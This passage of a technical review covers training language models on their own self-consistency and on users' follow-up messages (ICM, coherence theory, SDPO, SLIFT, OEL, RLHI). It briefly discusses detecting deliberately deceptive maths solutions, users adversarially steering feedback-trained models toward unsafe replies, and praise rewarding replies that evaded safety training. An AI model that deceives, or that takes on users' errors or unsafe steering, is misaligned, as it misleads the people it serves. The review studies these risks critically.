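The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the model can infer each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow one concept. The contradictions are simple logical ones, where two different answers to a maths problem are both labelled correct, or A is labelled better than B and B better than A.

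Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the search works in small steps:

1. Label about eight examples at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favouring those with logical links to the ones already labelled. The search can also return to an old example and change its label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
4. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and choose the one with the highest U.
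5. Keep the new set if U rises. If U falls by d, keep it anyway with probability e^(−d/T).

The value T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues, a technique called simulated annealing. With α = 50, a change that reduces the sum by 0.1 lowers U by 5 points. The search accepts such a change 61% of the time in the first round but only 2% of the time after 1,000 rounds, so it can move away from a bad starting point early on. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

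The repair in step 4 matters because labelling everything "True" can also make the labels very predictable. Take 100 comparisons that form 50 opposite pairs. If the model predicts each correct label with a probability of 0.85, the sum is −16.3. If every label is "True" and the model predicts each with a probability of 0.99, the sum is −1.0. The useless labels therefore gain a lead of about 760 points, and the 50 contradictions, each counted twice, subtract only 100. In the experiments, maximising U alone left many contradictions. Without the logical checks, the search almost always ended with identical labels on a dataset of paired replies, but rarely on a test of true and false answers.

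After the search, the developer fine-tunes the model on the labels. The table shows the accuracy that Llama 3 models reached with labels from different sources.

| Task | ICM | Human or reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
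| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

On the first three tasks, the same models scored close to chance without examples. People were right on only about 60% of the blog posts. ICM beat the human labels on the third task, but those came from one crowdworker per example, so the result doesn't show that ICM beats careful expert judgment.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the models were just good at ignoring bad labels. They randomly flipped some correct labels until the accuracy matched ICM's. Prompting with these labels gave worse results, so ICM's mistakes seem to be less harmful than random ones, perhaps because they fit the model's existing concept of the task. But when Wilson and colleagues corrupted rewards, errors that followed a rule did more harm than random ones. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since one comes from examples in a prompt and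 the other from gradient updates, but they show that "systematic error" can mean different things.

In the largest test, Wen and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with a version of ICM that fine-tunes on part of the data and relabels the rest. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. A production reward model from Anthropic scored this assistant about the same on average as an assistant trained with human labels, higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. But on a direct test of the reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average.

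ICM can only bring out concepts that are already salient in the pretrained model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When ICM had to pick the better poem in each pair, it did no better than guessing. The model's general knowledge could not reveal that preference, and it cannot reveal what one particular user wants either. People also have to define the task and check that the model interprets it as intended. Contamination is another possible problem because the Llama models' pretraining data may have included some of the public benchmarks, though the Claude training data was new to the model.

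### What the 2026 theory proves

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + ...

The score χ is the logarithm of the answers' joint probability, so −χ is the number of bits needed to describe them. ICM uses a similar score, in which each answer is conditioned on all the others, not only the earlier ones.

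Maximising coherence can mean passing over the most likely answer to each question. In one of their examples, mustard is the most popular choice for burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is the most popular for chips, also at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers because 30% of people choose it.

The link to accuracy comes from a bound. Suppose someone knows the right answers to N randomly chosen questions. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between accuracy on those questions and accuracy on all of them is at most

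√[ (−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N ]

For a set of answers that takes 50 bits to describe, with δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 23 percentage points when N is 1,000 and 73 points when N is 100. With no known answers, the formula gives no guarantee. Coherence makes a check against known answers more reliable but can't replace it.

Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that the pretrained model already contains the equivalent of those known answers, so maximising coherence alone can be enough. They first called coherence the optimal form of this kind of regularisation, but in a revision they narrowed their main theorem to the claim that using the prior closest to the real data maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They note that another method could still do better in ordinary cases.

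In a small experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly redid its answers to 100 maths problems, with some of its other answers in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from about 30% to 40% on problems outside the set. In early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, inaccurate pattern. Drawing half the samples with the original prompt reduced this, much as a KL penalty would. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%.

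### When a consistent falsehood wins

In the first version of the paper, Qiu and colleagues reject the objection that coherence would favour any consistent conspiracy theory. They argue that a pretrained model has read so much that most false stories clash with something it has learned.

This depends on which questions the set includes. Suppose a false story is so widespread that the model assigns it ten times the probability of the true one. If each story makes its own answers equally predictable, the odds stay at 10 to 1 however many questions we add. Now add three well-known facts, each with a probability of 0.9 under the true story and 0.1 under the false one. Each fact multiplies the odds in favour of the true story by 9, so all three multiply them by 729, and the final odds are about 73 to 1 in favour of the true story.

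More answers therefore help if they involve facts that the model predicts with confidence and the false story contradicts. ICM's result on TruthfulQA is encouraging because that test focuses on common misconceptions. A library's closing time is a much harder case, since closing at six and closing at eight are equally consistent with almost everything else a model has learned.

ICM can revise any label in its set, but the user's messages in a conversation are fixed. If a user wrongly says that the library closes at eight, a reward for fitting the conversation favors a reply that repeats the error over one that corrects it.

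Qiu and colleagues also tested whether coherence can expose deliberate deception. They asked GPT-5 for both honest and "incorrect but convincing" solutions to groups of about five related maths problems. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another.

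That is a striking result for such a weak judge, but it doesn't show that being plausible across many related contexts is "equivalent to actually being truthful", as the first version claims. The request was for convincing errors, not for errors that support one another, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the signal would catch a model trained to deceive.

The choice of model that supplies the probabilities also matters. In another of their comparisons, coherence agreed better with answer quality when it was measured under larger pretrained models than under chat models. The evidence is thin, because it covers eight answering models and measures quality by popularity ratings, but it is a reason not to let a chat assistant judge its own coherence.

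None of these studies trained a deployed model continuously on a coherence reward. Li and colleagues used simulated conversations, Jaques and colleagues and Wen and colleagues used fixed datasets, and the maths experiment by Qiu and colleagues changed only the prompt. Qiu and colleagues saw answers become unnatural after many rounds, and they warn that accuracy could fall without limit if the questions come from a niche with few known answers. One user's conversations could easily be such a niche. Each new reply would also have to fit the assistant's earlier replies, so an uncorrected mistake would increase the reward for repeating it.

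## Learning from the user's next message in hindsight

A user's message such as "No, it closes at six" contains useful information, but the signals described so far don't capture it well. Next-token loss on the message teaches the model to write objections, and a coherence reward favours replies that fit the earlier mistake. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) proposed treating the message as evidence about the reply before it. The method adds the message to the prompt, measures how it would have changed the model's reply, and trains the model to reply that way without seeing the message.

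### Rescoring the reply

The method uses three pieces of text: the conversation so far (x), the model's reply (y) and the user's next message (o).

1. The model writes y in response to x, and the software records the probability of each token.
2. The user sends o.
3. The software builds a second prompt from x and o, with a note that o is a future user message that should guide the answer.
4. The software runs the model over the old reply again with this prompt and records the new probability of each token. The model writes nothing new.
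5. Each token gets its own advantage, a number that acts as its reward:

advantage = log p(token | x, o, earlier tokens) − log p(token | x, earlier tokens)

6. A policy gradient step then raises or lowers the probability of each token according to its advantage. The step applies to the original prompt, without o.

The probabilities in step 4 come from the hindsight distribution, which is the model's distribution over replies when it also sees the user's next message. If a token's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.03 in hindsight, its advantage is log(0.1), or −2.3. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the advantage is log(2.5), or +0.9, and if it stays the same, the advantage is zero.

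In one example from the paper, the assistant drafted an email and the user asked for a more formal version. Words such as "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" got large negative advantages. A single score for the whole email could not have singled out those words. When a user followed a request for an email with the unrelated question "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout, so the question caused almost no update.

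A user who leaves after the reply provides no o, and the method learns nothing from that exchange.

### Why this is self-distillation

Training the model to match its own hindsight distribution produces the same update on average. At one position in the reply, let π(v) be the probability of token v without the user's message and q(v) its probability with it. The loss is KL(π ‖ q), with q held fixed as the target, and its gradient has two parts:

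∇KL = Σ ∇π(v) × log[π(v) / q(v)] + Σ ∇π(v)

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. In the first, ∇π(v) equals π(v) × ∇log π(v), and log[π(v) / q(v)] is minus the advantage A(v). A step that reduces the loss therefore goes in the direction

−∇KL = Σ π(v) × A(v) × ∇log π(v)

This is the policy gradient, averaged over every token the model might have written at that position. The token the model wrote gives an unbiased estimate of that average with less computation, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use this estimate in their experiments.

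The two versions can still differ on a single reply. Suppose the model wrote "eight" and the user corrected it to "six". Matching the whole distribution directly raises the probability of "six", while the one-token version only lowers the probability of "eight", and the freed probability goes mostly to tokens that were already likely. Both versions also treat the earlier part of the reply as fixed, so neither penalizes a bad opening for the bad sentences it leads to.

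The method is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) had introduced it two months earlier for tasks with feedback such as error messages from running a program. On competitive-programming problems, it reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The gains grew with model size, which makes sense because the model has to work out its mistake from the error message. Unlike an error message, a user's message may be inaccurate.

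### Does it maximise what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises a hidden reward: how much the user values the reply. They first assume that users tend to choose the next message that is most valuable to them:

p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y)

Here r is the value to the user of continuing with message o, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. They then assume that the model uses the message as a perfect Bayesian would:

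π(y | x, o) = π(y | x) × p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)

Combining the two and averaging over the messages the user might send gives

average of log[π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

The paper concludes that raising the advantage raises the hidden reward r, up to a normalisation term, log Z, but that term depends on the reply. If a reply becomes better by 10 units whatever the user writes next, r and log Z both rise by 10 and the advantage doesn't change. The user's choice of message doesn't change either, so it contains no evidence of the improvement. At best, the method can learn the part of a user's satisfaction that affects what they write.

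The Bayesian assumption also implies the wrong update for complaints. Users are more likely to say "That's too long" after a long reply, so a Bayesian who saw only that message would raise the probability that the reply was long. SDPO is meant to lower that probability, and can do so because the prompt presents the message as guidance for the answer, not as a reaction to it. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their assumptions "clearly idealized" and offer the result as an interpretation, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

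### Results on logged conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, about 20,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. Its creators selected them from the much larger WildChat collection because they contained signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. About 6,000 had no follow-up message. The other 14,000 yielded around 50,000 interactions, each with a context, a reply and the next message.

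The table shows scores before and after training on these conversations, and after training on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model chooses the model's replies over a reference model's, corrected for length. IFEval tests whether replies follow explicit instructions. The hard prompts come from ArenaHard-v2 and cover maths and coding. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

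| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

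Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-8B improved by 1.1 points on IFEval, or about six of the benchmark's 541 prompts. Two versions of Olmo3-7B, another open model, gained 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. The smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts. The researchers also chose the learning rate by trying several values on that model, which may have favoured it.

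Imitating the logged replies can't explain SDPO's gains, because ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B on those replies reduced its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. But this comparison is weak evidence of how SDPO would perform against a fair alternative, because the replies were often poor examples to learn from. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written them, some were worse than Qwen3-4B's own, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

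Using other models' replies also weakens the link to the theory. The one-token estimate is unbiased only if the current model sampled the token. With logged replies, the software would have to sample a new token from the current model at every position for the proof to hold. Even then, it would be training the model on partial replies that the model might never write.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from what the users said. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) examined self-distillation on maths problems, where the model acting as teacher sees a worked solution that the student doesn't. Teachers that saw only the problem often did as well as those that also saw the solution. The largest gains came when the teacher used a reasoning mode that the student lacked, whether or not the teacher had seen the solution. An equivalent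 test for SDPO would pair each reply with a follow-up from an unrelated conversation. The benchmark comparisons by Kleine Buening and colleagues don't include this test, but the smaller gains from random conversations suggest that the content of the messages matters.

### Adapting to one user

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested personalisation with simulated users. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B summarised posts for a user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, played the user and commented on each summary. After 50 interactions, or only about three updates at 16 interactions each, the updated model's summaries won more than 85% of comparisons with the original model's. After 200 interactions, they won more than 95%.

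The updated model did as well as, and sometimes better than, the original model that had the user's preferences in its prompt. In another run, the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the model reversed what it had learned.

In a longer test, Qwen3-8B trained on three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user because smaller models were too unreliable. Qwen3-8B kept following the earlier preferences while it learned new ones, which is encouraging for persistent updates.

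These conditions were favourable because the simulated users were told to comment only on their stated preferences, and the same model then judged the results using the same description. The judge was also told to ignore factual correctness, so a summary could win by being shorter and friendlier even if it had become less accurate. Real users often say nothing about the style they want, and their messages may be about several things at once.

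### When the model misreads the user

SDPO needs no separate reward model because the language model itself interprets the user's next message. If the model misinterprets that message, the error goes directly into the update, with no outside check to catch it.

The same happens if the user is wrong. Suppose the model correctly answers that the library closes at six, giving "six" a probability of 0.80, and the user replies, "No, it closes at eight." If this reply lowers the probability of "six" to 0.10 in hindsight, the advantage of "six" is −2.1, and the update pushes the model away from the right answer. The reply might have less effect if the model had learned the closing time well, but users are most likely to correct a model on subjects it has learned less well.

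Vague complaints may be hard to use even when they are right. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested the same log-ratio on wrong solutions to logic and maths problems. They compared the signal at the first error with its level elsewhere in the solution, measuring the difference in standard deviations. A negative value means the signal penalises the error. For Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, a correct reference solution in the prompt gave +0.11, while a GPT-5.2 critique that identified what was wrong gave −0.62. A critique the small model wrote itself gave only −0.07.

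They argue that finding a mistake requires a search, which a model doesn't do when it only rescores existing text. A user who writes "You forgot to convert grams to kilograms" has already found the mistake for the model, but "That's wrong" contains less information than the reference solutions that failed in this test. The test used long chains of reasoning, so the problem may be smaller in ordinary chat, where the fault is often easy to see.

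Polite users cause a different problem. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small agents every night on the attempts that users seemed to approve of. In one test, simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their task. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. Kongsilp's agents trained on whole attempts rather than hindsight probabilities, but no method can recover information that the user didn't have. SDPO has a related weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw slightly positive advantages in some cases where the user had changed the subject, which a user may do because they have given up.

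They also acknowledge that SDPO alone cannot tell benign messages from adversarial ones, so users could deliberately steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest that adding principles to the hindsight prompt might help, since the model would then interpret the message in light of those principles.

### How widely a correction should apply

"Make it shorter" could be a request about one email, a preference for all emails, or a sign that the model's replies are too long for everybody. SDPO's loss doesn't distinguish between these. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect a request for a more formal email to make the model more formal when that user needs help with work emails, but the formula has no term for work emails or for that user. How far the change spreads depends on which prompts the network treats as similar.

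Suppose 80% of users ask for shorter replies and 20% ask for more detail, and the model can't tell from their first message which kind of user it is talking to. In hindsight, it gives a short reply a probability of 0.9 for those who want shorter replies and 0.1 for the others. With these distributions as fixed targets, the policy with the smallest average loss has the average of their log-odds:

0.8 × log 9 − 0.2 × log 9 = 1.32

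This corresponds to a probability of 0.79. The model gives everyone short replies most of the time, including the people who asked for long ones. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for the reversed KL divergence, where the best student matches the plain average of the targets, which is 0.74 in this example.

In both cases, the student has to imitate a teacher that has information the student will never see. Training can fail completely when that information matters a lot. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), an agent trained by self-distillation became much less certain of its next token. Its entropy rose from 0.009 to 1.27 in 12 steps, and its reward eventually fell to zero. The agent's teacher saw special guidance for each task rather than messages from users, so the result is better evidence of a risk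 in the general method than of what will happen in chat.

A separate adapter for each user would stop one person's preferences from affecting other people, but a user's request about one email could still affect the next poem they ask for.

### Selective self-learning

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this problem with a system called SLIFT. A frozen copy of the model splits each user message into separate points, then compares each point with the original request. Let V be the set of replies that would fully satisfy that request.

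- A point is a Fix if every reply in V has to meet it.
- A point is a Spec if some replies in V meet it and others don't.
- Anything else is Null, including unrelated requests, contradictions and remarks too vague to act on.

When a user has asked for a short explanation of a scientific idea, a follow-up that corrects a fact or reminds the model about length is a Fix. A request for a kitchen analogy is a Spec, because an explanation can be good without one. A request for an unrelated poem is Null.

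SLIFT then trains two LoRA adapters. The Generalist learns from Fixes by self-distillation, with only those points in the hindsight prompt. A second KL term keeps it close to the original model, as in

loss = KL(Generalist ‖ original model with Fixes) + λ × KL(Generalist ‖ original model without them)

The Specialist learns from Specs. Given a new request and the Generalist's draft, it either leaves the draft unchanged or writes a short instruction for improving it, which the Generalist then follows. An optional preference can therefore affect a reply without becoming part of the model's default behaviour.

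For Qwen3-8B, 19.4% of the points in a set of real user messages were Fixes, 42.9% were Specs, and 37.7% were Null. If those labels are roughly right, a method that treats every message as a lesson for all future replies misuses most of the content.

The table shows average scores on MemoryBench, a benchmark that measures how well a system learns from simulated feedback.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
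|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| SDPO | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT, both adapters | 55.9 | 53.2 |

SDPO made the model clearly worse on some tasks, which its averages don't show. On tasks with long inputs and long outputs, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 46.7 to 42.1. The Generalist alone also scored below the untrained model, at 43.7, and only the full system scored above it, at 49.7.

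Better handling of scope doesn't fully explain SLIFT's lead. The Specialist also lets the model revise its draft, which SDPO doesn't, and the Generalist has the extra KL term. In one test with Ministral3-14B, Li and colleagues removed the Specialist and trained the Generalist on both Fixes and Specs. It scored 51.1, compared with 51.4 when they discarded the Specs. Making optional preferences the default therefore did little measurable harm, but MemoryBench doesn't directly test whether one person's preference shows up in replies to someone else.

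There is stronger evidence that the model has to learn when to leave a reply alone. When the researchers trained the Specialist only on cases that needed a change, Ministral3-14B scored 57.6 on IFEval, below both the untrained model (65.9) and the full system (69.7). In the full system, the Specialist changed at most 18% of replies on any test.

Training on real messages improved scores less than training on simulated ones. Li and colleagues had another model check the feedback, and it judged that 97.0% of tasks with simulated users came with relevant, specific and actionable feedback, compared with 50.4% of tasks with real users. This gap is also a reason to discount the personalisation results for SDPO.

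SLIFT doesn't check whether a correction is true. If the model treated a user's false claim about closing time as true, the claim could be labeled a Fix, and the Generalist would then learn it as a default. The model being improved also assigns the labels, so a model that interprets feedback poorly will also label it poorly.

### Online experiential learning

A developer can also have the model write down general lessons from many interactions before changing any weights. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, March 2026) proposed this method, called OEL. The model reads past interactions one at a time and adds to a list of lessons. A frozen copy with these lessons in its prompt then acts as the teacher. The student writes new replies without seeing the lessons, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's, using the same KL loss as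 SDPO. The updated model goes back into use and collects new interactions for the next round.

This gives the developer some control over scope, because they can specify how general the lessons should be in the instructions for writing them. Dong and colleagues asked for rules that would be useful beyond the current game board. The lessons are also plain text, so a developer could read and edit them before using them to update the weights, though the experiments didn't include this step.

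The researchers tested OEL on two small text games whose rules the model had to discover. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, Qwen3-4B won 7.5% of games before training. It won 7.8% after training with raw game records in the teacher's prompt, and 21.4% after training with lessons extracted from those records. With the lessons in its own prompt and no weight update, it won 18.2%. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) reports a similar problem with raw records in other agent tasks. A teacher that sees a complete successful attempt may reward copying it, even when a different action is better at that point.

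Lessons from the model's own games worked better than lessons from a larger model. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 7.3% to 31.1% with its own lessons and to 22.7% with lessons from Qwen3-4B. Its IFEval score stayed close to the original. The score fell when Dong and colleagues trained it on replies written by the teacher, which suggests that training on its own replies helps a model retain other skills.

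The Frozen Lake board had only nine squares, and after every move the model received feedback on whether it had hit a wall, fallen into a hole or reached the goal. Users give feedback less regularly and can be wrong. If many users repeat the same mistake, OEL could turn it into a general lesson, and each conversation that repeated the mistake would make the lesson look better supported.

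## Turning user reactions into scores

The hindsight method uses the full text of a user's message. An older and simpler approach reduces the reaction to a number, or to a judgment that one reply was better than another. Scores are easy to collect in bulk and work with standard training methods, but they don't record why the user reacted that way.

### From a reaction to an update

The table lists common conversions and some of the ways they can go wrong.

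| Reaction | Usual conversion | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | +1 or −1 | The user liked the tone, or agreed with an opinion |
| Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | A positive or negative reward | The user accepted it only to rewrite it |
| Asking the same question again | −1, or a pair in which the later reply is better | The user wanted a second version |
| A correction | −1, or a pair in which a revised reply beats the original | The user was wrong or had changed their mind |
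| Thanks | +1 | Politeness, before checking the answer |
| Moving to another subject | +1 or 0 | The user gave up |
| Leaving | Usually nothing | Success or failure |

Software can assign these scores by looking for keywords. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) subtract a point for words such as "incorrect" or "redo" and add up to a point for words such as "thanks". They shrink the score if the next message is about something else. Keyword matching takes almost no compute, but it could easily give "Thanks, but it still crashes" a positive score. Other systems use a language model to judge the reaction.

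A score can go straight into the policy gradient as a reward. A pair needs a different loss, and the usual choice is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It starts from the KL-penalised optimum in the first section, which can be rearranged to give the reward:

reward = β × log(π* / π_ref) + β × log Z

Two replies to the same message share the same Z, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. DPO assumes that the probability of preferring y⁺ to y⁻ is σ(difference in reward), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The loss is then

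loss = −log σ( β × [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

Before training, π equals π_ref, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "It closes at six" and halves that of "It closes at eight", the bracket becomes log 4 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22. The loss depends only on how much the better reply's probability changes relative to the worse one's, so training can also lower it by making the worse reply rarer without making the better one more common.

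### How often users give feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports a search for user feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from a website where people try out chatbots. One author read 300 conversations, discarded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Users repeated or rephrased a request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, corrected the model 18 times, told it that it was wrong without further detail 13 times, and expressed approval only 9 times.

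Finding feedback automatically was much harder. A language model flagged 134 passages in the same conversations as feedback, of which 58 were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. The researchers then used it to extract about 174,000 examples from the full collection, roughly 15 negative for every positive. At the same error rate, about 75,000 of these would be genuine.

Some of the errors are debatable. In one conversation, a user asked how the model worked and then whether they could make one on their own computer. The software classified the second question as a request for missing information, while the human reader took it as a new question.

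Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback. When they used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback, 61% of the messages it flagged contained some, but it found only 36% of the feedback.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger count, covering the WildChat collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of all user messages as another attempt at the same task with some feedback, and 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were classified as another attempt with feedback. These percentages depend on a broad definition. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, and then how different social classes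 see it, which could just as well be a follow-up question as another attempt at the first one.

Praise is rare, and sometimes undesirable as a training signal. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the examples they read, users praised the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. On LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety training, so rewarding the model for praise would have reinforced harmful replies. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were of higher quality than average.

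Accurate feedback may also apply only to the person who gave it. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has added a requirement, but the first recipe may have been good. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to classify negative feedback from real conversations. The model classified 47.9% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of the model's classifications.

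### Whether the feedback helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint leads to a better answer. For replies that users had complained about, GPT-4o-mini produced two replacements, one by revising the reply using the complaint and one by writing a new reply from the original request alone. A reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, compared the two. When the reward model was also given the complaint, it chose the revised reply 48% of the time. Without the complaint, it did so 19% of the time.

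They then fine-tuned two small models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, using the complaints increased scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86 for Vicuna-7B and from 5.77 to 6.32 for Mistral-7B. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely. They also tried a simpler method that encourages praised replies and discourages criticised ones, and its results were also mixed.

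Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons underrate feedback because the judges can't recognise the improvement. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and had Gemini 3 Flash add one error to each, in four different ways. For example, it removed a condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that the command would delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised the faulty answers, with or without a message explaining how to fix them.

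The message raised the share of repaired answers from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% for Qwen3-8B. In a smaller test, saying only that the answer was wrong raised this share by 3 and 10 percentage points, respectively. With complaints from real conversations, the share of revisions that resolved the complaint rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

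The researchers then selected cases where only the revision with feedback solved the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. On real conversations, it chose the successful one in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, with ties counted as errors. It often seemed to favor changes in style. Judges also did worse on problems that a similar model couldn't fix without help, which makes sense if judging and fixing require the same knowledge.

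This is a good reason not to rely on a model to judge whether feedback is useful. But the artificial complaints were always true, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users are right. On real conversations, "resolved" only meant that a model thought the revision had addressed the complaint, and a model that has read the complaint has an obvious advantage in addressing it. Those judgments also agreed poorly with a human's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the artificial errors.

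None of these revisions changed the model's weights. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it. Bias in the judge could more easily explain a near tie between two rewrites than a 20-point drop on WildBench.

### Reinforcement learning from human interaction

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, got better results from training. Their approach, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), includes two ways to make preference pairs from conversations.

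The first, user-guided rewrites, uses messages in which a user tries again and gives feedback. The model uses the message to revise its earlier reply, and DPO trains it to prefer the revision to the original. For example, if a user complains that an essay is too short, the model writes a longer one and is trained to prefer it to the short one.

The second method, user-based rewards, also works when the user never replied, because it relies on their past messages. A language model uses those messages to write a persona, a list of up to five points about how the user likes to be answered. The model being trained then writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores them using the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair.

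Both methods also put the persona in the prompt during training, so the model learns how a description of a user relates to the replies that user would want.

Jin and colleagues used WildChat data from users with 3 to 100 English conversations and meaningful feedback, which left 1,268 people for the rewrites. They replaced every ChatGPT reply with one from Llama because they were training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and didn't want to train it on ChatGPT's output, but they kept the users' messages the same. A complaint could therefore refer to a fault in ChatGPT's reply that Llama's replacement didn't have.

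The last five conversations of 100 users were held out for testing. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows how often o3 preferred the model's reply when the model's prompt included no persona.

| Training | Fit to the user | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites from scratch, without the user's feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
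| User-guided rewrites | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Rewards without a persona | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| User-based rewards | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Rewrites guided by user feedback raised the overall score by 19.5 points, while rewrites made without it raised the score by 13.8, so the feedback accounts for 5.7 points of the gain. Personas added 3.4 points to the reward-based method. When the models also had the persona in the prompt at test time, these differences grew to 7.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

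The scores for fit may overstate RLHI's performance, because o3 judged fit against a persona written with the same instructions used in training. In a separate test, ten people preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one in 73% and 74% of comparisons. This confirms that the training helped, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the users' feedback.

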